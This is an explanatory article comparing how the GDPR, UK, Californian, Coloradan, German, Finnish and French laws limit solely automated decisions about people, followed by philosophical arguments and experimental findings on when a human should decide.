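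The 2023 case and the 2026 fine appear to cover different stages of the same process. For suspected fraud, the AP's published findings mention only temporary deactivations, and the AP found no human involvement in those. The Court of Appeal was considering permanent deactivations. Uber said that people were involved in these, but the court was not persuaded that their involvement was real. A company could therefore fail the test twice for one driver, once when software blocks the account and again when an employee confirms the block without a proper review.

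Other drivers asked Uber for information about how it matched them with rides, set prices and calculated average ratings. The claim against Ola concerned a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of that case. The court held that both companies had wrongly refused these requests, and that drivers must receive enough information to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it.

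According to *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court's Uber & Ola rulings*, a notice from IViR, a research institute in Amsterdam, the rulings recognised a right to meaningful information about the logic used for matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing. This lends some support to treating work allocation as significant. However, the rulings concerned access to information and did not decide whether the companies could lawfully automate these decisions. WIE International is now asking a court to decide that question for Uber in a class action.

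The drivers won, but they did not get their answers immediately. In October 2023 the court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

### What a person can find out about the logic

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone subject to an Article 22 decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and about the decision's significance and expected consequences. The CJEU clarified this requirement in February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to Thomas Helbing's summary of the judgment, the organisation must explain its procedure and principles so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It does not have to disclose the algorithm, and giving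 only a complex formula is not enough.

A refused borrower might learn, for example, that the lender used three late payments and two recent changes of address, that the late payments lowered the score most, and that the score would have passed the cutoff without them. The borrower could then spot a late payment recorded by mistake, which would not be possible with only a general leaflet that lists "payment history and other factors" as the basis for scores.

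Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but the organisation can't refuse disclosure just by citing them, as SCHUFA did with OQ. The organisation can submit the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much to disclose. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual score calculations, PPC Land reports.

The standard is easier to meet for a score based on a few known factors than for one produced by a language model. An employer could say that the model compared an application with a job description, but might not know why it gave 61 points instead of 75. The model could produce a fluent explanation on request, but that explanation might not describe how it reached the score. An employer that cannot find out how its tool uses applicants' data will struggle to give the explanation the CJEU requires.

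The right to an explanation is strongest for solely automated decisions, so an organisation that denies having made one has a reason to withhold the information that could prove otherwise. The Amsterdam court reduced this weakness by expecting Uber to back up its claim of human review, and the SCHUFA ruling reduced it for people whose lenders rely on a score produced by another organisation.

Many people will never ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them, because they do not know they have a right to it. In a survey the AP published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents were unaware of this right.

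## How laws limit fully automated decisions

A decision that counts as solely automated and significant may still be lawful. Legislators have limited such decisions in five main ways: banning them with exceptions, permitting them with safeguards, requiring notice and a right to opt out or appeal, allowing only people to make adverse decisions, and confining automation to cases without discretion. Countries often combine these approaches. A few limits work differently. For example, Canada's depend on a system's impact level, and the EU AI Act's concern oversight of high-risk systems.

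### A ban with exceptions

Article 22(2) of the GDPR lists three exceptions to the ban on solely automated decisions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

Each exception has conditions. Under Article 22(3), an organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards, which need not be the same three. Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

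Under the EU regulators' 2018 guidelines, a fully automated decision is necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would achieve the same goal. An online lender whose software refuses an application within seconds could argue that it has to assess borrowers before lending, but that may not make it necessary to assess them by software alone. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one job may have no practical way to draw up a shortlist without software.

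The hypothetical employer with 400 applicants would have a harder time showing that automatically rejecting 380 of them is necessary rather than convenient, because a recruiter could look through every application in a day. The guidelines set no threshold between 400 and tens of thousands. An employer can also strengthen its case for automation by employing too few recruiters.

The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, but a borrower who has to agree to an automated decision to get any decision has little choice. Consent would be more convincing if the lender also offered a decision by a loan officer, at the same price and without a long delay. A benefits office can rarely rely on consent, because a claimant who needs money for rent cannot realistically refuse.

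The exception for decisions authorised by law leaves much to national parliaments, so protection varies between countries. It also leads to disputes about whether particular statutes comply with EU law. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's provision on credit scoring did, and the CJEU left that court to decide the question.

Article 22 prevents automated refusals only when no exception applies. When one does apply, the safeguards let people object to a refusal, but they may come too late even if the organisation follows the rules. For example, a mortgage applicant can ask for human intervention after the software has refused the loan, but by then the seller may have found another buyer for the house.

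### The Commission's proposal to loosen Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that included new wording for Article 22. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of conditions under which organisations may make them. Rijo describes this as an attempt to change how regulators read Article 22, which they treat as a prohibition. The three exceptions would have survived, so this part of the proposal arguably changed the article's emphasis more than its substance.

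The change to the contract exception was more important. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The employer with 400 applicants would only have to show that hiring someone required choosing between them, which is always true, and would no longer have to explain why nobody read their applications.

There is a reasonable case for this change. The current test can rule out automation because a slower human process exists, even when the software is at least as accurate and anyone refused can ask for a review. Lenders also struggle to predict how a court will apply the word "necessary". But almost every commercial service involves a contract, and almost every contract requires some decision about whom to serve and on what terms. If the exception applies even when a human could decide, it exempts most private-sector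 decisions from the ban.

National governments negotiate such proposals in the Council of the EU. The Council presidency circulated a compromise draft in February 2026. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, found that the change to the structure of Article 22 appeared to have been dropped, and welcomed this. However, the negotiators had reached a fourth version by June, according to the Council's *Presidency Note* (2026).

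The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Germany objected, among other things, that the changes' likely effects had not been assessed. Rudl describes the provisions on cookies, AI training and pseudonymised data (data in which a code or other substitute replaces a person's name). White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, describes largely the same provisions and adds those on reporting security incidents. Neither mentions a change to Article 22, which is consistent with the Council having left it as it is, but two news summaries could have left out a smaller amendment.

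A rule can also change while the text of its article stays the same. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that reforms removed from the Council's draft had largely reappeared in recitals and in guidance from regulators. Recitals are not directly binding, but they influence how courts read the articles. If the final law included a recital with the Commission's view of "necessary", a lender could cite it in court even though Article 22 had not changed.

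The European Parliament had no position in October 2026 and expected to agree on one in February 2027. It must then negotiate a final text with the Council, in talks that include the Commission. Until a new law takes effect, Article 22 applies in its current form.

### Permission with safeguards

The United Kingdom has reversed its default rule on fully automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the law as moving from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The old Article 22 still governs earlier decisions.

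A British lender no longer needs a contract, consent or a statute to automate a loan refusal, but it still needs an ordinary legal basis for using the applicant's data. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on automated decisions that use sensitive data. It also bars solely automated significant decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new legal basis for purposes such as preventing crime, under which organisations don't have to weigh their interests against the person's.

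Article 22C sets out four safeguards. The organisation must give people information about the solely automated decisions it has taken about them, and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. For a refused borrower, this is close to what the GDPR already requires when a lender relies on a contract or consent. The reform matters more where the organisation can rely on neither, for example when a company screens people who are not its customers, or when no statute authorises a public body to automate.

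The main weakness of this design is that it depends on people to object. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applicants and 5 per cent of the refusals are wrong. If one in five of those 500 people contests the refusal, and reviewers correct 80 per cent of the mistakes they see, 80 wrong refusals are corrected and 420 are not. Perfect reviewers would raise the number corrected only to 100, while twice as many people contesting, with the same reviewers, would raise it to 160. An organisation that wanted the safeguards to work would therefore do well to explain the decision clearly in the refusal letter and include a simple way to object.

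Article 22C also sets no deadline for the human intervention and does not suspend the decision in the meantime. Someone whose benefit has stopped could wait weeks for a review without the organisation breaching any fixed time limit in Article 22C. The Secretary of State could fill this gap by making regulations under Article 22D about how and when organisations must provide each safeguard.

The same article gives the Secretary of State a more controversial power to make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions count as having a similarly significant effect. One minister could declare that approving a batch with one click never counts as meaningful involvement, while another could declare that a quick look at a score does, which would take a whole class of decisions outside the safeguards. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations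 but cannot amend them, so this is a weaker check than requiring a new Act.

Section 80 has a separate rule for the police, under which a decision is significant only if its effect is adverse. The general rule omits the word "adverse". This supports the ICO's draft view that the general rule also covers favourable decisions, since Parliament could have used the same word to exclude them.

The police may withhold the four safeguards for certain reasons, such as to avoid prejudicing an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect whom the police cannot inform therefore gets a human review automatically, unlike a refused borrower, who has to request one. Parliament could have extended this automatic review to other serious refusals, such as those that stop someone's income, to cover people who never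 complain.

Section 80 sets a much narrower test for the intelligence services. A decision is "entirely automated" only if the process gives a human being no opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. If an officer could open a queue of refusals but never does, those refusals would fall outside that definition, even though they would lack meaningful human involvement under the general rule.

### Notice, opt-out and appeal

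California lets people opt out of some automated decisions before they are made. Its privacy regulator completed rules on automated decision-making technology in July 2025, and businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The rules apply to businesses covered by the California Consumer Privacy Act, mainly larger companies and those that handle a lot of personal data. They do not apply to government agencies, such as state benefits offices.

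The rules concern technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace, or substantially replace, human decision-making. A business substantially replaces it when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet three conditions:

- They know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
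- They review and analyse the output, along with any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions match three of the tests that European regulators apply to a reviewer: competence, information and authority. They do not mention time, but a recruiter who spent ten seconds on each application could hardly claim to have analysed it. An earlier draft of the rules also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many scores that people read before they decide. The regulator removed this wording, so a business can avoid the rules by having a suitable person review each case.

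A decision counts as significant only if it provides or denies financial services, housing, education, healthcare or work, including pay. Before using the technology for such a decision, the business must tell people what it is for, how it works and what would happen if they opted out. People can also ask afterwards how the technology reached its result about them.

A right to opt out of an automated decision may be stronger than a right to contest one. A tenant who opts out of a landlord's screening software before it runs cannot receive an automated refusal from it, and does not need to prove that the software made a mistake. The landlord must use another process. But people have to decide whether to opt out before they know the result, when they have little reason to expect a problem and may suspect that the alternative is slower.

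The opt-out requirement also has large exceptions. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision. The reviewer must know how to interpret the system's output and must consider any information the person submits. A business that makes many decisions will probably prefer this option, because only some of the people it refuses will appeal, but it would have to arrange an alternative for everyone who opted out. California's rules would then work much like the UK's.

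Another exception lets an employer hire without offering an opt-out if it uses the software only to assess how well an applicant would do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. The 380 rejected applicants in the hypothetical example could therefore receive a notice and an explanation but no opt-out or appeal. A similar exception applies to allocating work and setting pay. Applicants have no easy way to check whether an employer tested its software thoroughly before relying on these exceptions.

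Colorado's 2024 AI law, as passed, covered systems that were a substantial factor in an important decision, even if a person made the final choice. Someone who received an adverse decision would get a statement of the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong personal data and an appeal. The appeal would have to allow human review "if technically feasible", unless an appeal was not in the person's interest, for example because delay could endanger their life.

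Giving people the reasons for a decision and a chance to correct the data behind it is useful because it addresses a common source of error. A borrower who learns that the lender counted someone else's debt can point this out without knowing anything about the model. The feasibility condition is odd, since an organisation can nearly always ask an employee to read a file, though it may not want to pay for it.

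Businesses objected to the law's cost and breadth. In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed its start from February to 30 June 2026 to allow more time to negotiate changes. The 2024 text is therefore still useful as an example of how legislators can design an appeal, but it is a less reliable guide to what companies in the state must now do.

### Adverse decisions reserved for people

Some laws allow software to prepare an adverse decision but require a person to make it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, does this for drivers, couriers and others who find work through companies such as Uber, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under Article 10(5), a human being must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that causes the worker equivalent harm. The directive gives member states until 2 December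 2026 to put it into national law.

This rule is stricter than Article 22 of the GDPR because it has no exceptions for contracts or consent, so a platform cannot ask drivers to accept automatic suspension in its terms. It is also clearer, since nobody has to work out whether a three-day suspension is "similarly significant". If the directive had applied to Uber between 2018 and 2022, Uber's argument that its fraud suspensions were usually brief would have helped it much less.

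The directive also requires that the people who oversee the system have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing it. This should make it safer for a reviewer to reverse many suspensions, even when a manager wants to reduce fraud quickly.

A platform must give a worker written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. That may be too long for a driver who needs the income, but a person should already have considered the case once.

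A weakness of this design is that urgent cases must wait for a person. If someone has stolen a driver's account and is using it to pick up passengers, a delay of a few hours could be dangerous. A platform could keep staff on duty to handle such reports, though a large company can afford this more easily than a small one. A better rule might allow a very short automatic block in defined emergencies, but require a person to decide the case within hours and the platform to give the driver full pay if the block was a mistake.

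A platform may also be able to harm a worker without suspending them. Its software could keep a courier's account open but send almost no orders. The courier would lose nearly all their income, even though no single allocation looked like a suspension. The phrase about equivalent harm may cover this, but the courier would have to notice the pattern and convince a court that it amounted to a decision. For ordinary allocation and pay, the directive relies mainly on information, regular evaluation and explanations.

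California has adopted a comparable rule for employers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, in 2025, according to Crowell & Moring's *California SB 947 ("No Robo Bosses Act")* (2026). Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a replacement, SB 947, in February 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. The California State Senate's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026) described SB 947 as the first law of its kind in the United States.

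Under SB 947, as summarised in CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. An employer that relies primarily on one must arrange a human review, notify the worker and provide access to data. In ordinary usage, "solely" means that nothing else supports the decision, and "primarily" means that the system's output is the main reason but other evidence also contributes.

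A warehouse's software might report that an employee is too slow. If the employer dismisses the employee because of the report alone, it relies solely on the software. If a manager also finds an earlier warning about speed in the employee's record, but would not have dismissed the employee without the report, the employer relies primarily on the software. If the manager dismisses the employee for threatening a colleague and mentions the report only in passing, the employer probably relies neither solely nor primarily on the software.

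The second category resembles the "solely or predominantly" wording that the European Parliament proposed for the GDPR in 2014. It applies to a manager who is involved but mostly follows the machine. Under European law, the treatment of such a case depends on whether the manager's involvement was meaningful.

An earlier version of the California Legislature's *SB 947* described the review in more detail. It would have barred an employer from using the system's output to discipline or dismiss anyone if the employer could not corroborate it, or if the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. Corroboration requires evidence from outside the system, which is harder to fake than a signature. For the slow warehouse employee, a supervisor might check whether a broken scanner had failed to record completed orders.

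That version also barred employers from using customer ratings as the only or primary input for employment decisions, so a delivery company could not have suspended couriers simply because their rating fell below 4.2. Once a year, workers could request the last 12 months of their own data that a system had mainly relied on in such a decision.

The rule is weakest where it is unclear whether a decision was based "primarily" on the software. An employer may claim that no review is due because the software was only one factor among many, and the worker will not know how much weight each factor had. An investigator could test this claim by checking how many dismissed workers the software had rated well. If there were hardly any, the other factors probably mattered little.

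Since January 2025, SB 1120, another Californian law, has barred health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide whether treatment is medically necessary. They must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own medical history and circumstances. An AI tool used in these reviews must not base its output solely on data about groups of patients.

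The law sets out what the person must consider, which is better than only requiring that a person make the decision. Reviews as quick as those reported at Cigna would plainly fall short of it. However, the law does not set a minimum time, so regulators need records of which files doctors opened and for how long. It also does not cover everyone with health insurance in California, because many employers pay their workers' medical costs themselves under plans that federal law largely shields from state rules.

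SB 1120 lets insurers approve care automatically, which has the same advantages as Canada's study permit model. But insurers decide how many doctors to employ. If too few doctors review refusals, patients wait longer or each case gets less attention, and requiring a doctor's review does not fix this by itself.

### Automation only where the rule leaves no discretion

Other laws limit automation according to the kind of rule being applied, rather than whether the outcome is good or bad. Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Discretion is freedom to choose the outcome, such as whether to impose a penalty, while a margin of assessment is freedom in judging facts or standards, such as how well a candidate performed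 in an oral examination.

Section 35a therefore does not authorise any particular system. The legislature has to authorise automation separately for each type of decision, as it did for online vehicle registration. This also fits the GDPR's exception for decisions authorised by law. Requiring a separate provision slows the introduction of automation, but it gives parliament or a ministry a chance to consider whether the rule is suitable for automation.

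A related German rule requires an authority that uses automatic systems to take account of relevant facts that a person supplies, even if the automatic process would not have picked them up. The income tax return includes a field where taxpayers can explain something that does not fit the form, and using it is a reason for an official to handle the return. This lets taxpayers get a person involved before the decision, without opting out of automation or waiting to appeal. A drawback is that some will use the field unnecessarily.

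German law treats fewer decisions as discretionary than an outsider might expect. A statute may use a vague term, such as living together as a couple, without giving the authority a margin of assessment, because a court can decide afresh whether the term applies. Section 35a might formally allow a legislature to automate that decision, even though making it well could require listening to both people and weighing conflicting evidence.

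German social benefits, including housing benefit, follow a looser rule in section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. An authority may automate a decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it does not need a separate authorising provision for each benefit. The rule works well only if the system can recognise when there is a reason to involve an official, which is hardest in cases that look ordinary in the data.

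Under Finland's Administrative Procedure Act, as amended in 2023, an authority may automate a decision only if it requires no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The vague question about a couple would therefore normally go to an official first, and software could then calculate the benefit from the official's answer.

The automated part must follow processing rules that people have written in advance, based on the applicable law. This excludes a model that learns from past cases whom to refuse. The systems still allowed resemble the payroll software that the French inquiry of 1975 found acceptable. The authority must also document the system and name those responsible for it, which makes it harder to blame a refusal on the computer.

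A Finnish authority may automate an adverse decision about an individual only if that person can request a free reconsideration, which a human must handle. This condition does not apply when the authority grants everything the person asked for. The law is mainly about discretion, but it also treats favourable and adverse outcomes differently.

In France, a 2018 act allowed public authorities to base more individual decisions solely on algorithms, and senators challenged it. The Constitutional Council, which reviews whether statutes are constitutional, upheld the provision on 12 June 2018, relying on several conditions. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it cannot explain them without revealing a protected secret, it cannot rely solely on the algorithm. If someone appeals within the administration, the authority cannot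 decide the appeal solely by algorithm.

The Council added that an authority must control the algorithm and its changes well enough to explain, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm applied to the person. It concluded that authorities cannot base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

This does not ban all machine learning. Developers usually train and test a model, then leave it unchanged until the next version, so it learns its rules from data but does not revise them while in use. The duty to explain may be the greater obstacle. An authority could approve every version of a language model and still be unable to give a claimant a detailed, reliable account of why their request was refused.

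A more general weakness of limiting automation to cases without discretion is that a strict rule can produce unjust results very consistently. The facts can be hard to establish even when officials have no discretion over the outcome. If a benefit ends whenever recorded income exceeds a limit, software will end it even if the record is wrong. An official might have to reach the same result from the same record, but could notice that the income looks odd and telephone the employer.

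Legislators can also make decisions easier to automate by removing discretion from the rules. A housing law might replace "reasonable rent" with a fixed maximum for each district. Claimants would get more predictable answers, and officials would have less scope to treat similar people differently. But the maximum may be too low for a tenant who needs a ground-floor flat because of a disability, and officials would have no discretion to raise it, even before the decision was automated.

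### A refusal of housing benefit under each design

Suppose a benefits office's software automatically refuses a tenant's claim for housing benefit because payroll records show an income above the limit. The records include a single payment of back pay, which the office should have spread over the months when the tenant earned it. The table applies each design as if it covered this office, although California's laws would not cover it.

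| Design | May the software issue the refusal? | How a person could find the mistake | When the mistake is likely to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions (GDPR Article 22) | Only if a law authorises it with suitable safeguards. There is no contract, and consent would rarely be free. | Without authorisation, an official must consider the claim first. With it, the tenant uses whatever safeguards that law provides. | The authorising law has weak safeguards, or the tenant does not use them. |
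| Permission with safeguards (UK Articles 22A to 22D) | Yes, if the claim involves no sensitive data. | The office informs the tenant, who can explain the back pay, obtain human intervention and contest the refusal. | The tenant does not object, or the review comes after the rent is due. |
| Notice, opt-out and appeal (California's privacy rules) | Yes, unless the tenant opts out. The office need not offer an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a person. | An official handles the claim after an opt-out, or a reviewer considers the tenant's evidence on appeal. | The tenant sees no reason to opt out beforehand and does not appeal afterwards. |
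| Adverse decisions reserved for people (Platform Work Directive, SB 1120) | No. It may calculate the income and propose a refusal. | An official checks the payroll record before refusing, whether or not the tenant complains. | The official accepts the calculated income without looking at the payments behind it. |
| Automation only without discretion (section 35a, Finland's 2023 law) | Yes, if the law authorises it and sets a fixed way to calculate income. No, if an official must judge how to treat the back pay. | The tenant reports the back pay on the claim form, or asks for the decision to be reconsidered. | The written rules do not deal with back pay, and the system treats the claim as routine. |

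## Arguments that a person should make the decision

An official who checks the tenant's payroll record may catch the back pay that the software missed. But the argument that people catch mistakes would weaken as software improved, and fail once software made fewer mistakes than officials. Philosophers and lawyers have therefore looked for arguments that would hold even then.

The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examined many of these arguments and concluded that none justifies a general right to have a person decide. The criticism is limited to high-volume government decisions, such as those on bail and welfare, for which plenty of past data exist. Huq also thought that software could not properly make decisions with an ethical element, then or in the foreseeable future. AI has changed dramatically since 2020, as The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*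 notes, so some premises on both sides need checking again.

People design, train and adjust every machine-learning system, so a right to some human involvement would add nothing. Huq reasoned that a right to a human decision adds something only if it requires human judgement after the software has classified the person. That judgement can come before the decision takes effect or on appeal, and an argument for requiring it at one stage may not support requiring it at the other. *The right to human decision*, a conference paper, describes the right as review by people with final authority and reports that governments with jurisdiction over most of the world's population have endorsed a version of it.

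### Dignity

A decision might wrong someone even if the result is correct, because of what made it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Respecting people includes recognising that they have their own view of their situation and of how a rule applies to it.
2. Software cannot recognise anyone as a person.
3. A decision that software makes alone therefore fails to respect the person, even if the result is right.
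4. When the decision has a significant effect, this failure is a serious wrong.
5. So a person should make such decisions.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who describes law as a way of governing that treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own". Germany's Constitutional Court relied on a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a provision that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, because it objected to treating people as objects and depriving them of their rights. Refusing someone a loan is far less serious, but the applicant might also complain of being treated as an object.

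Huq distrusts the word "dignity", partly because a 2011 survey found that justices of the US Supreme Court had used it in five senses. A more substantial objection to arguments from dignity is that people may not treat others with more dignity than machines do. A claimant may have to reveal debts or an illness to a powerful stranger, who ranks them in a few minutes and may dislike them. Some users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, found it easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. People who claim welfare face a lot of stigma, and an impersonal system might spare them some of it.

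A defender can reply that humiliating someone is different from failing to recognise them. A rude official could have recognised the person they humiliated, but software may be incapable of recognition even when it humiliates no one. This seems right, but it also means that a human signature is not enough, because a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on an insurance claim, as reported at Cigna, does not recognise the patient either.

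Favourable decisions are a harder problem for the argument from dignity. If automated decisions are disrespectful in themselves, a bank wrongs a borrower when its software approves a loan, and few borrowers would agree with that. The best answer is probably that people deserve a considered response when their claim is rejected, but don't need one when they get what they asked for. If so, dignity supports having a person decide beforehand only when the decision is serious and adverse.

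Current models give some reason to doubt the second premise. A language model can ask a tenant about their circumstances and take the answers into account, which looks a lot like recognition from the outside. Whether the model recognises anyone in the sense the argument requires is a philosophical question that better performance would not settle.

### Individual justice

Many people object to algorithms because they want a decision about themselves rather than about people like them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this ideal individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. Set out in steps:

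1. Justice requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them.
2. A predictive model works by generalising from earlier cases.
3. A person can assess a case on its own merits.
4. So justice requires a person to assess the case.

Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that the authority of predictive algorithms comes from patterns in a population, whereas that of courts has traditionally come from careful evaluation of the individual.

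People probably cannot meet this standard either. A loan officer who is wary of irregular income learned to be wary from other borrowers. Huq points out that even good judgement often relies on generalisations, and that nobody objects to seat-belt laws for resting on statistics about drivers in general. Designers can also give software evidence about the individual. The claim that people consider the individual while software considers only the group assumes that organisations set up the work that way.

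Huq accepts a narrower version, which depends on the difference between predicting the future and establishing the past. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room who guesses that it is blue will probably be right, but someone looking at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because they would notice if it were another colour.

Suppose a company finds that 90 per cent of drivers with a certain pattern of detours are cheating passengers. If it suspends every driver with the pattern, it will also suspend the honest 10 per cent, such as a driver who often has to avoid roadworks. That driver's detours would have looked the same whether or not they cheated, so suspending them gives them less reason to be honest.

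Huq concedes this loss of deterrence but regards it as a problem for the state that gives the individual no right. Yet the honest driver seems to have a complaint too, because their actual conduct could not have protected them from the accusation. A borrower with a poor credit score has a weaker complaint, because the lender is estimating a risk, not accusing them of anything.

The narrower argument is that an accusation should not take effect without evidence about the particular case. When Huq was writing, getting that evidence usually required a person. A language model can now read a driver's explanation, compare it with roadworks notices and request a photograph. It learned to do so from other people's text, but an experienced fraud investigator also learned from other cases. Better machines could therefore meet much of this requirement, unless one accepts the strict ideal that Binns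 describes.

### Contest and reasons

In 2021 the legal scholars Kaminski and Urban made the case for a right to contest AI decisions. The underlying argument concerns what the affected person can do:

1. Someone who faces a serious adverse decision should be able to argue against it, including with facts and reasons that nobody foresaw.
2. Arguing is worthwhile only if whoever receives the argument can understand it and change the result.
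3. Software cannot do this.
4. So a person must hear the argument.

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that a court's work is distinctive because the affected party can take part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Participation also affects what counts as a good explanation. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and Van Domselaar, 2025) bases rights to an explanation on the value of contesting a decision, which favours specific explanations, like those the CJEU requires, over general descriptions of a model.

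Huq tests the argument on a case described by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. No one discovered the error until one conscientious person looked into the result. Huq gives several reasons to doubt that everyone in Taylor's position should have access to such a person, even though it seems obvious that they should.

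One objection to human review is that reviewers also make mistakes. In 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines, which work like a simple algorithm. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply, and in some places nearly doubled. Another objection is that the people who appeal may be those with money, education or time, and some of them will have no good case. Huq doubts that reviewers can reliably tell these people from those who deserve to win.

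Appeals reduce the total number of errors only if reviewers reverse more wrong refusals than correct ones. Suppose a housing office's software refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. Thirty of those 50 appeal, as do 100 of the people it rightly refused. Reviewers reverse 24 of the 30 wrong refusals. If they also reverse 10 of the 100 correct ones, the number of errors falls by 14. If they reverse 30 of the 100, it rises by six. Even then, the appeals might be worthwhile, because a tenant can lose their home after a wrong refusal, while a wrong approval costs the office some money.

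Huq also argues that new facts are often irrelevant, because many rules list in advance which facts count. Huq overlooks the common appeal that one of those facts was recorded wrongly. For example, a tenant may accept the rule and its list of relevant facts but say that the recorded income is wrong.

Individual review can help someone who needs housing now, when an audit next year would come too late. The remaining objection is that it leaves the faulty system in place, so the agency would do better to improve its data and audit the results. But an agency can do both, and Huq accepts that individual reviews may help to reveal systemic faults.

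The premise that software cannot respond to an argument has become harder to defend. Chen and colleagues cited experiments in which adding ungrammatical distractions to a passage cut the accuracy of some reading programs from over 75 per cent to 7 per cent, but language models now summarise whole case files. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a tool planned in Nevada that would take hearing transcripts and documents from disputes over unemployment benefit, analyse them, and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim.

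There are still two reasons to prefer a person on appeal. If the model that made the original decision also hears the appeal, it may repeat its mistake, whereas a person is more likely to make different ones. And if the model's stated reasons are not its real ones, the tenant could refute them all without changing the result. A separate system might solve the first problem, and better methods for tracing a model's decisions might solve the second.

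This argument mainly supports an appeal after the decision, though it also supports a hearing beforehand when the harm would be hard to undo, as with an eviction. Huq is right that the appeal need not always go to a person, but whoever or whatever decides it must be able to consider new facts and reverse the result.

### How fair people find human and AI judges

According to a feature in The Nation (2026), robot judges only compute, and so cannot make people feel that anyone has listened to them. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this claim in two experiments with American adults. In September 2020, they gave each of 1,710 participants one of 24 versions of a story in which a man called John Smith lost his case. The case concerned a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or sentencing for manslaughter.

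The researchers also varied whether the judge was a person or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision method was easy to follow, like a flowchart, or too complex to describe simply. The story described both judges as highly competent. In the algorithm's version of a hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm assessed his credibility and emotions. Participants rated how fair the procedure was from 1 to 7. In March 2021, the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

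| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, first experiment | Effect on fairness rating, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm instead of a person | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Easy-to-follow method instead of a complex one | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the algorithm about half a point less fair. The gap was 0.35 points for the refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence, but the differences between the stories could have been due to chance.

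A hearing or an easy-to-follow method each made up for about half the gap in perceived fairness between an algorithm and a human judge. In the second experiment, people rated an algorithm with both features about as fair as a human judge with neither. But the features also raised the ratings of human judges, with no clear difference in the size of the effect, so an algorithm with both was still rated less fair than a human judge with both. A government could therefore replace a human procedure that lacks both features with an automated one that has them and keep about the same perceived fairness, but automating a human procedure that already has both would probably make it seem less fair.

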